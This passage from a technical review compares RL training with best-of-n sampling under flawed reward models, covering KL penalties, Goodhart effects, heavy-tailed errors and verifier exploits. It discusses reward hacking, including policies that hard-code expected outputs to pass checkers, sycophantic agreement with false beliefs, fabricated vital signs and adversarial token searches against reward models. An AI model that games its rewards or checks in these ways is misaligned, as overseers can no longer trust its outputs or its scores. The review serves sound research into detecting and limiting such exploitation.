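Gao and colleagues found that KL worked well within a single method, giving smooth curves with peaks at consistent places. They advise against using it to compare methods, for two reasons.

First, a model can change a lot without affecting the reward. Suppose the reference policy begins half of its answers with "Sure", and the trained model always does. If the word doesn't affect the proxy reward, the change adds ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats of KL and no reward. Ten such independent changes add 6.9 nats, which is more than the KL of best-of-1,000.

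The second is that a small KL divergence can matter a great deal, depending on which answers become more likely. Raising the probability of some harmful kind of answer from 1% to 10% takes only 0.14 nats if all other answers keep their relative probabilities, which is less than the KL divergence of best-of-2.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives an example in which the policy farther from the reference is less affected by the flaw. The reference policy is equally likely to give any of three worthless answers, and the proxy wrongly gives the second one a full point. A policy with probabilities of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15 is 0.280 nats from the reference, and its average proxy error falls from 0.33 to 0.15. A policy that raises the second answer to 0.40 and lowers the third to 0.27 is only 0.013 nats away, but its error rises to 0.40. KL limits how much the average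 error can change, but not whether it rises or falls. The limit is also loose. For errors within a range of width M, Wahi bounds the change by M · √(KL/2), which reaches M, the largest possible change, at 2 nats.

The curve also depends on how researchers pick its points. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) object to measuring KL and reward at successive points in a single training run, because longer training with a stronger penalty might have produced a better policy at the same KL. They instead trained a separate policy for each penalty strength, roughly to convergence.

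The KL distances reported for the two methods are not always measured the same way. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) used the standard formula for best-of-n but estimated PPO's KL as half the average squared log-ratio. This estimate is close to the plain average log-ratio near the reference policy, but the two can differ greatly further away. If every sampled answer had a log-ratio of 17.3, the plain estimate would be 17.3 nats and the squared one about 150. Most of their PPO runs stayed below 150 on this scale, while best-of-n went up to 8.4 nats. They warn that the two scales are not the same, and comparing the numbers directly would greatly exaggerate the difference between the methods.

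Comparing the methods by proxy reward avoids these problems when both use the same proxy, and it is probably more useful for a developer who wants to reach a certain score. But it misses changes that don't affect the proxy score, which KL would pick up. A careful comparison needs both numbers and some independent measure of quality.

### What a KL penalty changed

Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in their main RL runs, so those runs provide little evidence about the exponential tilt. Each point on the RL curve is the policy partway through a run with no penalty, which is generally not the same as a milder tilt, for the reason given in the section on training.

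They tested the KL penalty in a separate experiment, with a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and a proxy reward model of the same size. At a given KL, a penalized run reached a higher proxy reward, as the theory predicts, but the gold reward did not measurably improve. Because the penalty only widened the gap between proxy and gold, they left it out of the main runs.

In this experiment, a stronger KL penalty acted like early stopping. The KL and the gold reward leveled off sooner, at a point that an unpenalized run would have passed through anyway. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be very sensitive to the training settings. PPO already limits how far each update moves from a recent policy, which indirectly slows the growth of the total KL. This indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, but Gao and colleagues do not know why.

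Coste and colleagues found that, with a single proxy trained on noisy labels, a KL penalty coefficient of 0.2 eliminated overoptimization in PPO, but the final gold reward was much lower. One would expect this if the penalty mainly stops the policy from changing.

Eisenstein and colleagues came closer to testing the penalized objective, because they trained to convergence at every penalty strength. They used the same reward models for RL and best-of-n, on summarization and dialogue tasks. RL ended at much higher KL values than best-of-n. In many of the runs with a single reward model, the score from a larger evaluation model fell even as the training objective improved. A second evaluator, a general-purpose language model not trained on the preference data, showed more of this decline.

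The experiment shows that a KL penalty weak enough to allow large gains is also weak enough to allow overoptimization. It doesn't show that RL exploits the reward more than best-of-n at equal optimization strength, because the best-of-n runs stopped at n = 64, a KL of at most 3.2 nats, and the paper attributes the open reward hacking in RL to its larger KL.

### The exact tilt against best-of-n

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, avoids the imperfections of training by reweighting sampled answers to approximate the tilt. The reference policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores, and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters supplied the scores to optimize. Aouad and colleagues applied both best-of-n and the tilt to the same answers.

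They mainly wanted to know how the best achievable gold reward depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. They trained ten proxies of 0.6 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, found the peak gold reward for each, and fitted a straight line in √(ln M) to the peaks. The fit explained 99.2% of the variance for best-of-n and 99.1% for the tilt. With noisy labels, the figures were 95.1% and 94.7%.

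The two methods benefit from more preference data in nearly the same way. However, the R² values measure only how well the curves fit the shape of this relationship, so one method could still always have a higher gold reward. For the smallest proxy, a line in ln M fitted almost as well as the square root, with an R² of 0.990 for best-of-n, but the square root fitted significantly better for the larger proxies.

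The paper also proves a limit on the gold reward. Suppose the gold rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the reference policy picks among them without regard to reward. For any new policy within a KL budget of K and any t > 0, a standard inequality gives

t · gain ≤ K + ln E[exp(t · (r − μ))]

where the gain is the increase in mean gold reward and E is the average over the reference policy's answers. For a normal distribution the last term is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

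gain ≤ K/t + t·σ²/2

The right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Gold reward can therefore rise by at most 2σ at K = 2 nats and 4σ at K = 8 nats. This limit equals the exact gain, given earlier, from tilting on a normally distributed reward, so tilting on the gold reward itself would reach it.

Limited data also limits the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the data contains no information about the rest. If a fraction p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, the gain is at most σ · √(2 · ln(1 + 2pM)). With p = 1, this limit is 3.8σ for 600 comparisons and 5.2σ for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by only 37%. Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget of about ln(pM), because a larger one adds risk but cannot add much reward.

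The combined limit flattens out at large K but never turns downward, so it explains why gains slow down but not the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. That decline could come from something else, such as proxy errors on unusual answers. Real gold scores also weren't quite normal in the four prompts the paper examined. The most important limitation for comparing the methods is that nobody trained a policy in this study. It supports the claim that the ideal forms of RL and selection behave alike under a flawed reward, but leaves open whether PPO or GRPO would do the same.

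Wahi's paper has a small example in which one can follow both ideal methods exactly.

| Answer | Reference probability | Gold | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The proxy reward is nearly correct for the three common answers and much too high for the two rare ones. The mean gold reward starts at 0.31. Best-of-n raises it to a peak of 0.680 at n = 8, with a KL divergence of 1.11 nats, and the tilt raises it to a peak of 0.666 at β = 1/6, with a KL divergence of 1.15 nats. Under stronger optimization, the gold reward falls for both methods, and in the limit both return only answer e, which has a gold reward of 0.1. At its peak, the tilt has a slightly higher proxy reward than best-of-8 (0.785 against 0.776) but a slightly lower gold reward, because its higher proxy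 reward comes partly from answers whose proxy reward is too high.

If the proxy instead overrates a, the most common answer, the gold reward declines from the start with both methods, and no setting of either improves it.

### Several reward models at once

If one reward model has exploitable errors, a natural remedy is to train several and distrust answers on which they disagree. Coste and colleagues tested this on both methods, using a design modelled on Gao and colleagues'. They used a 1.4-billion-parameter policy from the open Pythia family and a 7-billion-parameter gold model, and in some runs they flipped 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. Their ensemble consisted of five proxies trained on the same data with different random seeds.

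They combined the five scores in three ways. One rule took the mean. A worst-case rule took the lowest score, so an answer scored high only if all five models gave it a high score. An uncertainty-weighted rule took the mean and subtracted a multiple of the variance.

With best-of-n, neither the worst-case rule nor the uncertainty-weighted rule led to overoptimization up to n = 12,500. Taking the mean still led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Combining them with a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it, with no notable loss of gold reward. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as large.

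So PPO overoptimized rewards that best-of-n did not. Again, the reason may simply be that PPO optimized the reward further. Without label noise, Coste and colleagues had trouble seeing any overoptimization in best-of-n. Using a larger n was not practical, because generating and scoring 12,500 answers for each of 1,000 prompts already took about 700 hours on A100 chips.

The two methods also failed differently. On a prompt asking for the closest airport to Seattle, the best-of-n response, selected with a single proxy, named the right airport but also mentioned an irrelevant flight from San Francisco. The PPO response named the same airport, then stated repeatedly, in slightly different words, that it was a major hub for several airlines.

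Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion about ensembles. They tested ensembles of reward models that differed in fine-tuning seed, as Coste and colleagues had, and ensembles of models that differed in pretraining seed, which are more diverse. The pretraining-seed ensembles worked better. On summarization, best-of-64 beat the reference policy 90% of the time with a pretraining-seed ensemble, 87.3% with a fine-tuning-seed ensemble and 85.3% with a single reward model.

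After RL, however, they found errors that all members shared. In dialogue, about 50% of answers were in list format, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was general quality. When the reward was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which makes factual errors less likely. An ensemble can't catch such errors because its members don't disagree. Coste and colleagues used labels from a gold model, so their tests would not have exposed a preference for length or lists that the gold model shared.

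### Overoptimization by sampling alone

Best-of-n can overoptimize without changing the weights. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder is likely to have overestimated the item's value. With more samples, the selected answer is more likely to be one whose proxy score is too high.

Their result, described in an earlier section, is that the gold reward changes direction at most once as n grows. The gold reward can therefore rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout, depending on how it varies with the proxy score.

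The experiment reused 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts from Coste and colleagues' data. The proxy reward models, each with 44 million parameters, were trained on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, with and without label noise. In some runs the gold reward rose and then fell. In others the proxy conflicted with the gold reward from the start, and the best choice was not to select at all.

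In a more controlled test, Khalaf and colleagues made the proxy accurate except at the top of its range, where higher proxy scores meant lower gold reward. An error in only the top 5% of answers was enough to affect the results. With about 50 or more samples, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen temperature achieved a gold reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n.

The right temperature is the one at which the gold reward and the proxy quantile are uncorrelated among the answers that the sampler returns. Sharper selection helps while the correlation is positive and hurts once it is negative.

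Softer selection also only partly fixes the problem. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studied models that control robots, using a verifier to score each candidate action for safety and task progress. As n grew, selection increasingly favored actions that the verifier had scored too highly. Moderately soft selection improved outcomes, but no single setting was best for both safety and task success under every type of error, and the paper describes the benefit as modest.

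An ordinary accuracy test can miss the problem, as with the rare overrated answers in the section on the tilt. *Whether or Where?* (2026) studies proxies that equal a bounded gold reward plus an error. In that setting, how often very large errors occur determines whether more sampling can eventually lower the gold reward. The correlation between proxy and gold affects how large n must be before that happens.

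## Can training exploit a flawed reward in ways that sampling does not?

Training can exploit a flawed reward in two ways that picking the best of a modest number of answers cannot. It can change how the model produces answers, so that high scores no longer correlate with quality. It can also make an extremely rare answer common if the reward overrates it by enough. A KL penalty counters the first problem but may do nothing about the second.

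### The argument over filtering and RL

In the December 2022 thread under Buck's forum post, davidad based his warning about the first problem on two premises. The first is that human raters make systematic mistakes, such as preferring a well-argued fabrication to "I don't know". The second is that a model trained to predict text keeps some of the correlations in that text between what raters notice, such as impressive reasoning, and what they want, such as consistency with known facts. In his view, RL would break these correlations, while filtering finished answers would keep them.

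This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The thread distinguishes two mechanisms. In causal Goodhart, the measure and the goal are correlated, but raising the measure directly doesn't advance the goal. Children in homes full of books tend to read well, but delivering books to a home doesn't teach anyone to read. In extremal Goodhart, the correlation holds in the ordinary range but fails at the extremes. A two-page answer may be better than a two-line one, but a fifty-page answer is probably worse than both.

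davidad considered causal Goodhart a huge problem for RL but not for equally powerful filtering. Erik Jenner suggested how it could arise inside a network. If somewhat separate parts of the model produce truth and high ratings, a weight update can strengthen the second without the first. Filtering changes neither part.

Buck's reply relied on the exponential tilt, which multiplies the probability of all answers with a given score by the same factor. The share of sound answers at each score therefore stays the same, as it does under best-of-n. Buck concluded that which method does worse at a given reward depends on the joint distribution of scores and true quality, and that there is no general reason to expect it to be RL.

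davidad had thought that the KL penalty in RLHF was only PPO's limit on each update. After learning that there was also a penalty for distance from the original model, he felt "slightly better about RLHF now, but not much". He expected gradient training to collapse onto a few answers before the penalty began to act. The coverage collapse described in the section on training shows that this can happen, at least in a worst case.

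### A model with three parts

Sam Marks, Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas worked out an example in which davidad is right. A model has three parts that contribute to each answer. Part A aims to be both true and persuasive, B only true, and C only persuasive. Their outputs a, b and c are normally distributed random numbers, and three weights that add up to 1 determine how much each part counts:

truth = w_A · a + w_B · b

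persuasiveness = w_A · a + w_C · c

The raters can measure only persuasiveness. Suppose each weight is 1/3, each variance is 1, and the means are 1 for a, 1 for b and 2 for c. Average persuasiveness is then 1 and average truth is 0.67. About one answer in 59 has a persuasiveness of at least 2, and answers at exactly 2 have an average truth of 1.17. Filtering for persuasiveness also raises average truth, because a high value of a raises both.

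Now suppose RL can change only the weights. Part C has the highest mean, so RL gives it all the weight. Average persuasiveness is again 2, but truth is 0, which is worse than before training.

The result depends on the means. If A had a mean truth of 2 and C a mean truth of 1, RL would give all the weight to A and reach a truth of 2, while filtering to the same persuasiveness would reach only 1.5. The example shows that RL can do worse than filtering, but not that it usually does.

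Paul Christiano replied that the model in the example cannot represent the distribution that filtering produces. He argued that with a KL penalty, the mismatch can arise only from such a capability limit. The example's numbers support his argument. A model flexible enough to represent the tilted distribution would raise persuasiveness to 2 at a KL divergence of 2.25 nats, and its average truth would be 1.17, the same as with filtering. Christiano thought that without a penalty, the outcome depends on the details of gradient descent.

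Marks agreed that the model's lack of flexibility mattered, and he doubted that real networks could represent the tilt very well either. He was more worried about the assumption that a model's abilities compete for a fixed total weight, since he had no idea how far they trade off in practice. He was also skeptical that the example explains the overoptimization people observe, because best-of-n also overoptimizes and this mechanism cannot affect best-of-n.

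The example also shows why a developer might choose RL anyway. If c had a mean of 5, RL would reach a persuasiveness of 5 with every answer, while filtering would need about ten billion draws to find one such answer.

### What a broken correlation costs in KL

Jenner gave a simpler example in which each answer has a proxy score and a quality score. The two scores are normally distributed and positively correlated. If one draws 1,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, it will probably have high quality too. If one instead changes the distribution so that a typical answer's proxy score is as high as the old 99.9th percentile, quality depends on how one makes that change.

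Suppose both scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the correlation ρ is 0.5. The 99.9th percentile is 3.09 above the mean. If a policy raises the average proxy score by x and the average quality by y, and nothing else changes, its KL divergence from the original is

KL = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (2 · (1 − ρ²))

For x = 3.09, the KL divergence is smallest at y = ρx ≈ 1.55, where the policy is the tilt and the divergence is 4.8 nats. Raising the proxy score alone, with y = 0, gives a divergence of 6.4 nats. A KL penalty therefore favors the change that preserves the correlation, and this preference grows with the strength of the correlation. At ρ = 0.9, raising the proxy score alone gives a divergence of 25 nats, while at ρ = 0.1 the two options have almost the same divergence.

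The KL penalty can lead training to raise quality even when the proxy reward alone would not. Suppose separate weights in the network control the average proxy score and the average quality. Without a penalty, the gradient of the proxy reward raises only the average proxy score. With a penalty, a high proxy score without the usual quality adds extra KL, so later steps raise quality until the policy reaches the tilt. Real networks don't have one weight for each average, and Jenner was unsure what changes RLHF makes in them. But recipes without a KL penalty have no term that would restore the correlation between proxy score and quality if training broke it.

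The extra KL that Gao and colleagues found with PPO at equal proxy reward is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the policy is exploiting the reward. A policy's total KL has two parts, one from the change in the distribution of proxy scores and one from the change in the mix of answers at each score. Best-of-n and the tilt change only the distribution of scores. The second part grows whether quality ends up lower or higher than usual for the score. With ρ = 0.5, raising both quality and the proxy score by 3.09 takes 6.4 nats, the same as raising the proxy score by that amount and leaving quality unchanged.

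PPO and best-of-n had similar gold rewards in those experiments, but this didn't reassure davidad. The gold reward in such a study corresponds roughly to what a human rater would approve, and he was concerned about the gap between that approval and what a research group would conclude with unlimited time to examine the answer.

The commenters also disagreed about extremal Goodhart. Rohin Shah expected filtering to suffer more from it, because RL can reach a high score by changing how the model works, while filtering has to find more and more extreme outputs of the same model. davidad thought extremal Goodhart would rarely matter, since some answers should be both as convincing and as useful as possible. Jenner was less sure. If raters prefer simple answers because they feel confident judging them, and the simplest answers tend to be false, the best-rated answers may be bad whether RL or filtering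 finds them.

### One sentence with an enormous score

Lawrence Chan accepted Buck's argument provided the proxy has no huge upward errors. He imagined a million ordinary sentences with scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, plus one adversarial sentence with a score of 100,000, all equally likely under the original model. Filtering for scores above 99 leaves about 10,000 ordinary sentences and the adversarial one, so it returns the adversarial one about one time in 10,000.

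No β lets the tilt noticeably improve the ordinary answers while avoiding the bad one. The tilt returns the bad sentence more than half the time unless β exceeds about 7,200. At that β, the best ordinary sentence is only 1.4% more likely than the worst, and the average ordinary score rises from 50 to 50.1. To return the bad sentence as rarely as filtering does, the tilt would need a β of about 21,700, which would barely change the relative probabilities of the ordinary sentences.

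Filtering above 99 has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the original model. The table compares it with three other policies at the same KL.

| Method | Chance of the bad sentence | Average score otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering above 99 | 0.01% | 99.5 |
| Best-of-270 | 0.03% | 99.6 |
| Tilt | 38% | 50.1 |
| Tilt, with scores clipped at 100 | 0.03% | 99.6 |

Best-of-270 rarely returns the bad sentence here because best-of-n can raise a sentence's probability by at most a factor of n. It would take about 693,000 draws to return the bad sentence half the time. Clipping the reward also protects the tilted policy, because the bad sentence then scores no higher than the best ordinary one.

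This example weakens Buck's argument more than the three-part model does, because the network represents the tilt perfectly and the KL penalty works as intended. The tilt doesn't change the share of sound answers at each score, but it gives much of the probability to the only answer that scores 100,000, which is a bad one.

### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a more general result about extreme scores. It calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. If the reference distribution is heavy-tailed and has a finite mean, then for any target M and any positive KL budget, however small, there is another distribution whose mean exceeds M and whose KL divergence from the reference is within the budget.

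The proof takes a high threshold t and raises the probability of scoring above it to c/t, for a constant c. The mean score then rises by at least about c. The KL divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which that probability increased. With a heavy tail, this logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t increases.

Suppose, for example, that the original model's score exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1, so that its mean is 1.5.

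| Threshold | Chance of exceeding it, before | After | KL (nats) | Rise in mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10⁻¹² | 0.001 | 0.020 | 15 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.0001 | 0.0031 | 150 |
| 10⁸ | 10⁻²⁴ | 0.00001 | 0.00043 | 1,500 |

Each row's gain is ten times that of the row above it, with less than a sixth of the KL. If the scores were normally distributed, a KL of 0.020 nats could raise the mean by at most a fifth of a standard deviation. For a heavy-tailed reward, KL-regularized RL has no optimal policy, because the constant Z in the tilt's formula is infinite at every β.

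Kwa and colleagues extend the theorem to language models when the text so far fully determines the model's situation and the reward depends only on the finished text. Both conditions hold in ordinary chatbot training. The proof doesn't assume that the reward's errors are independent of true quality. If quality has a light tail, a small KL also keeps average quality close to the original model's. The policy can then earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no better than the original model, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart.

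The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the KL would both keep growing during training, which could still improve quality. They are more pessimistic about setups that hold the KL at a fixed target, where training can sacrifice ordinary quality for more severe exploitation without exceeding the target.

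They also prove that if errors and true quality are independent, both have sufficiently light tails, and quality has no upper limit, then average quality under the optimal policy grows without bound as β falls.

This requires the proxy's error to be independent of quality. In one counterexample, quality follows a standard normal distribution. The proxy scores very good and very bad answers exactly but adds light-tailed noise with a mean of zero to the scores of middling ones. The proxy is therefore unbiased at every level of quality, yet the answers with the most extreme scores are nearly all middling, so strict filtering yields average quality.

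### Do real reward models have such errors?

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. The larger model, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model, and those scores looked approximately normal. The evidence from its scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens was ambiguous but consistent with a light tail.

They also searched directly for token sequences with very high scores. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340. Outputting this sequence 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. Heavy-tailed exploitation therefore wasn't worthwhile for this reward model, although the search couldn't cover all possible sequences.

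Overoptimization also happens with light-tailed rewards. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this is because errors and quality are not independent. Answers with large errors may contain features that the proxy rewards but people dislike.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, tested heavy-tailed proxy rewards. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and a KL penalty and used a stronger reward model as the gold reward. They made the proxy heavy-tailed by raising the absolute value of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping its sign. As KL grew, the gold reward rose and then collapsed, while the proxy reward generally kept rising.

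Raising scores to a power doesn't change their order, so best-of-n would have returned the same answers before and after the change. This is a clear but artificial example of an error that affects training and not sampling. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that ordinary reward models have such heavy tails.

The second experiment used an attack that searches for token sequences that a reward model wrongly scores very highly. During training with a KL penalty, the reward distribution developed a heavier upper tail, and the gold reward again rose and then fell. A reward that looks light-tailed on ordinary answers can therefore behave differently once a policy searches for its weaknesses. But the attack passed the policy's token IDs directly to the reward model without the prompt, so the policy had more ways to exploit the reward model than it would in normal training.

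Rare exploitation can also be hard to see in the finished model. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, the forum version of the theorem, points out that the bad policies behave like the original model almost all the time. A commenter objected that training would have to sample the extreme answers to learn from them, and that developers could easily catch such outliers in the training scores. One of the post's authors accepted the criticism but still worried about future methods in which a model might learn from situations it simulates internally, where developers couldn't inspect the scores.

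For current methods, the objection seems right about single enormous scores. In Chan's example, a run that drew a million answers from the original model would have a 63% chance of drawing the bad sentence at least once, and that sentence's score of 100,000 would stand out. A moderate error on a rare kind of answer would be much harder to notice.

### Bounded rewards and stronger penalties

The simplest remedy is to bound the reward, as the forum version recommends. Programs that play Atari games, for example, commonly clip changes in the score to between −1 and 1. Training against quantiles bounds the reward automatically.

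Clipping has a drawback when extreme outcomes are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits are heavy-tailed. With clipped rewards, the agent would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

Another remedy is to limit how much more likely any answer can become. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer does this by choosing at random from the top fraction of the original model's answers. Chan noted in the 2022 thread that a quantilizer gets the highest expected proxy reward among policies that can't do more than t times worse than the original under any possible cost function. Best-of-n approximates a quantilizer and makes no answer more than n times as likely, so this limit can be seen as protection against the worst possible error.

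Zhang and colleagues replace KL with a Rényi divergence of higher order, which penalizes large increases in probability more heavily. They prove that for a broad class of tails, including many heavy ones, a fixed Rényi budget limits how far the average reward can rise. At order 2, the optimal policy reweights each answer in proportion to how far its reward exceeds a threshold, instead of exponentially. In Chan's example, with a budget of 4.6 nats in this divergence, the optimal policy returns the bad sentence 1% of the time, and its other answers score about 85 on average. This is much safer than the exponential tilt, but best-of-270 returns the bad sentence less often and its other answers score higher on average.

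In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the gold reward leveled off under Rényi penalties instead of collapsing. Every run used β = 1, and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence, so the comparison somewhat favors the Rényi penalties. Part of their benefit may come from penalizing more strongly.

### How sampling fails at large n

Selection also eventually fails when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove this for keeping only answers that score above a threshold, when error and quality are independent and the error has a sufficiently heavier tail. As the threshold rises, the average quality of the answers that pass falls back to the original model's average. In the forum comments, one of the researchers expected the same for best-of-n.

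Training and best-of-n sampling differ in how fast they can increase the reward. Suppose the probability that a score exceeds x is exp(−√x), which gives a heavy-tailed distribution with a mean of 2. The mean score is 13 for best-of-16 and 58 for best-of-1,000. KL-regularized RL can make the mean arbitrarily high with any KL budget above zero.

Best-of-n can also fail without a heavy tail. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose the scores of both kinds of answer follow normal distributions, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy rises at first and then falls towards zero. The best wrong answer catches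 up at roughly

n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2 · (σ_w − σ_c)²) )

If correct answers' rewards have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers' rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.25, n* is about 3,000. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.5, n* is only about 7. The formula does not account for how common correct answers are, and Yano and colleagues caution that n* is not exactly the best n.

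Increasing n from 1 to 2 improves accuracy exactly when a correct answer usually outscores a wrong one. Developers often test reward models on such pairs, but good results on these tests are weak evidence of accuracy at n = 1,000.

Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that doesn't need labels showing which answers are correct. It fits two normal distributions to the scores, treats the one with the higher mean as the distribution of correct answers, and estimates n* from the fit. The rule would mislead on problems where wrong answers score higher on average.

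Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, instead adjust the selection rule for each prompt. Their method estimates how the scores are distributed near the top, then chooses between aggressive selection, like best-of-n, and a more cautious rule. They use "heavy tail" differently, to mean that many answers to a prompt score close to the maximum of a bounded scale, and they recommend caution on those prompts based on their analysis. Their method beat fixed rules on maths, multiple-choice and preference tests with a range of models.

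### Finding overrated answers before training

Bounding the reward doesn't help if the reward overrates a rare kind of answer by an ordinary amount. In Dandapanthula and colleagues' stylized case, described in the section on the tilt, an error of one point was enough. Their proposed remedy, envelope sampling, changes which answers experts check before training.

Normally a developer samples answers from the original model, has experts label them, and uses the labels to correct the reward. If the answers that the reward overrates are rare, the sample will probably contain none. Envelope sampling instead targets the answers that optimization would lead to. The developer trains a model against the current reward, draws answers from it, and accepts each with a probability that is higher for rarer answers. Experts label the accepted answers, the developer corrects the reward, and training starts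 again from the original model.

The theory assumes that training reaches the exact tilt and that the true and corrected rewards are both close to the current one. Let h be the true reward, r the corrected one and ρ the distribution of the labeled answers. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that the trained model's shortfall on the true KL-regularized objective is at most

(1/(2β)) · C · Var_ρ(h − r)

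Here C is the largest factor by which an answer's probability under any model that training might plausibly produce can exceed its probability under ρ. The envelope takes each answer's highest probability under any of these models, then rescales these probabilities to add up to one. Using the envelope as ρ makes C as small as possible.

The test used trivia questions where the user states a wrong belief and an AI judge rewards agreement. The original model was wrong 3.1% of the time. Tilting it toward the judge's reward at β = 0.25 raised this to 37.7%. After 256 labels on the original model's answers, the error rate was still 33.5%, while the same number of labels on envelope samples reduced it to 2.1%.

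The second test trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded completeness, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs such as blood pressure. Another AI model used eight labeled notes to rewrite the judge's instructions. When those notes came from the original model, training raised the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs from 1.6% to 19.8%. When they were envelope samples, the share fell to 1.0%. A stronger AI model supplied the labels and the final ratings in place of physicians.

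Most of this benefit may come from labeling an optimized model's answers, rather than from the extra step that favors rare ones. In a separate clinical comparison, Dandapanthula and colleagues also labeled the judge-trained model's answers without that step. Of 192 notes, 29 had severe fabrications after labeling the original model's answers, 4 after envelope sampling, and 1 after the simpler method. The extra step mattered in a simulation where the judge overrated four bad answers by different amounts. The optimized model concentrated on the most overrated one, so labeling its answers corrected that error but missed the other three.

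## Does training against a verifier concentrate optimization more than sampling?

Training and sampling concentrate optimization equally in their ideal forms. Against a pass/fail verifier, both can at most discard the failing answers and keep the passing ones in their original proportions. In practice, training can also favor a few passing answers over others with the same score, and it can change the model's behavior on tasks where nobody sampled or checked any answers.

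### The limit for pass/fail rewards

Let p be the reference policy's pass rate on a prompt. The tilt multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same factor, e^(1/β)/Z, and that of every failing answer by 1/Z, where Z = 1 − p + p · e^(1/β). The new pass rate μ therefore satisfies

ln(μ/(1 − μ)) = ln(p/(1 − p)) + 1/β

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* suggests choosing a target pass rate and calculating the penalty strength β from it, since the pass rate is easier to interpret.

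As β shrinks, μ approaches 1 and the policy approaches the reference policy conditioned on passing, which the paper calls the filtered model. Best-of-n approaches the same distribution as n grows, because the chance that all n draws fail, (1 − p)^n, goes to zero. In the filtered model, every passing answer is 1/p times as likely as under the reference policy. The log-ratio is therefore −ln p for every passing answer, and so is the KL divergence. Neither ideal method can exceed this divergence.

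Suppose 1% of the reference policy's answers to a coding problem pass because they are correct, and 0.01% pass by exploiting the checker, for instance by hard-coding the expected outputs. Then p = 0.0101, and the limit is 4.6 nats.

| β | Matching n | Pass rate | KL (nats) | Exploits among all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 7.0% | 0.08 | 0.07% |
| 0.2 | 91 | 60.2% | 2.10 | 0.60% |
| 0.1 | 534 | 99.6% | 4.55 | 0.99% |
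| 0.05 | 1,519 | >99.99% | 4.60 | 0.99% |

Exploits make up about 1% of the passing answers in every row, no matter how hard one optimizes. A billion draws would give almost the same result as 1,519.

This protection requires exploits and honest solutions to earn exactly the same reward. Suppose the reward also includes a small bonus for short answers, so that exploits earn 1.1 and honest solutions earn 1. Under the tilt, exploits then make up 2.6% of passing answers at β = 0.1 and 60% at β = 0.02. Best-of-10,000 returns an exploit 63% of the time.

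The limit also doesn't help on problems the model can't solve honestly. If the only passing answers are the 0.01% that exploit the checker, the limit is 9.2 nats and the filtered model exploits the checker every time. The tilt at β = 0.1 exploits it 69% of the time, compared with only 1% for best-of-100. Best-of-n would need about 11,600 draws to match the tilt. On such problems, even ideal training at an ordinary β exploits the checker more often than any practical amount of sampling.

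### Many policies with a perfect score

Without a KL penalty, the objective is the pass rate, so every mix of passing answers gets the same score. In the coding example, a policy that always exploits the checker scores as perfectly as the filtered model, but its KL from the reference policy is at least 9.2 nats. A policy that always gives one particular honest answer, with a reference probability of one in a million, has a KL of 13.8 nats.

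The KL divergence of any policy splits into three parts:

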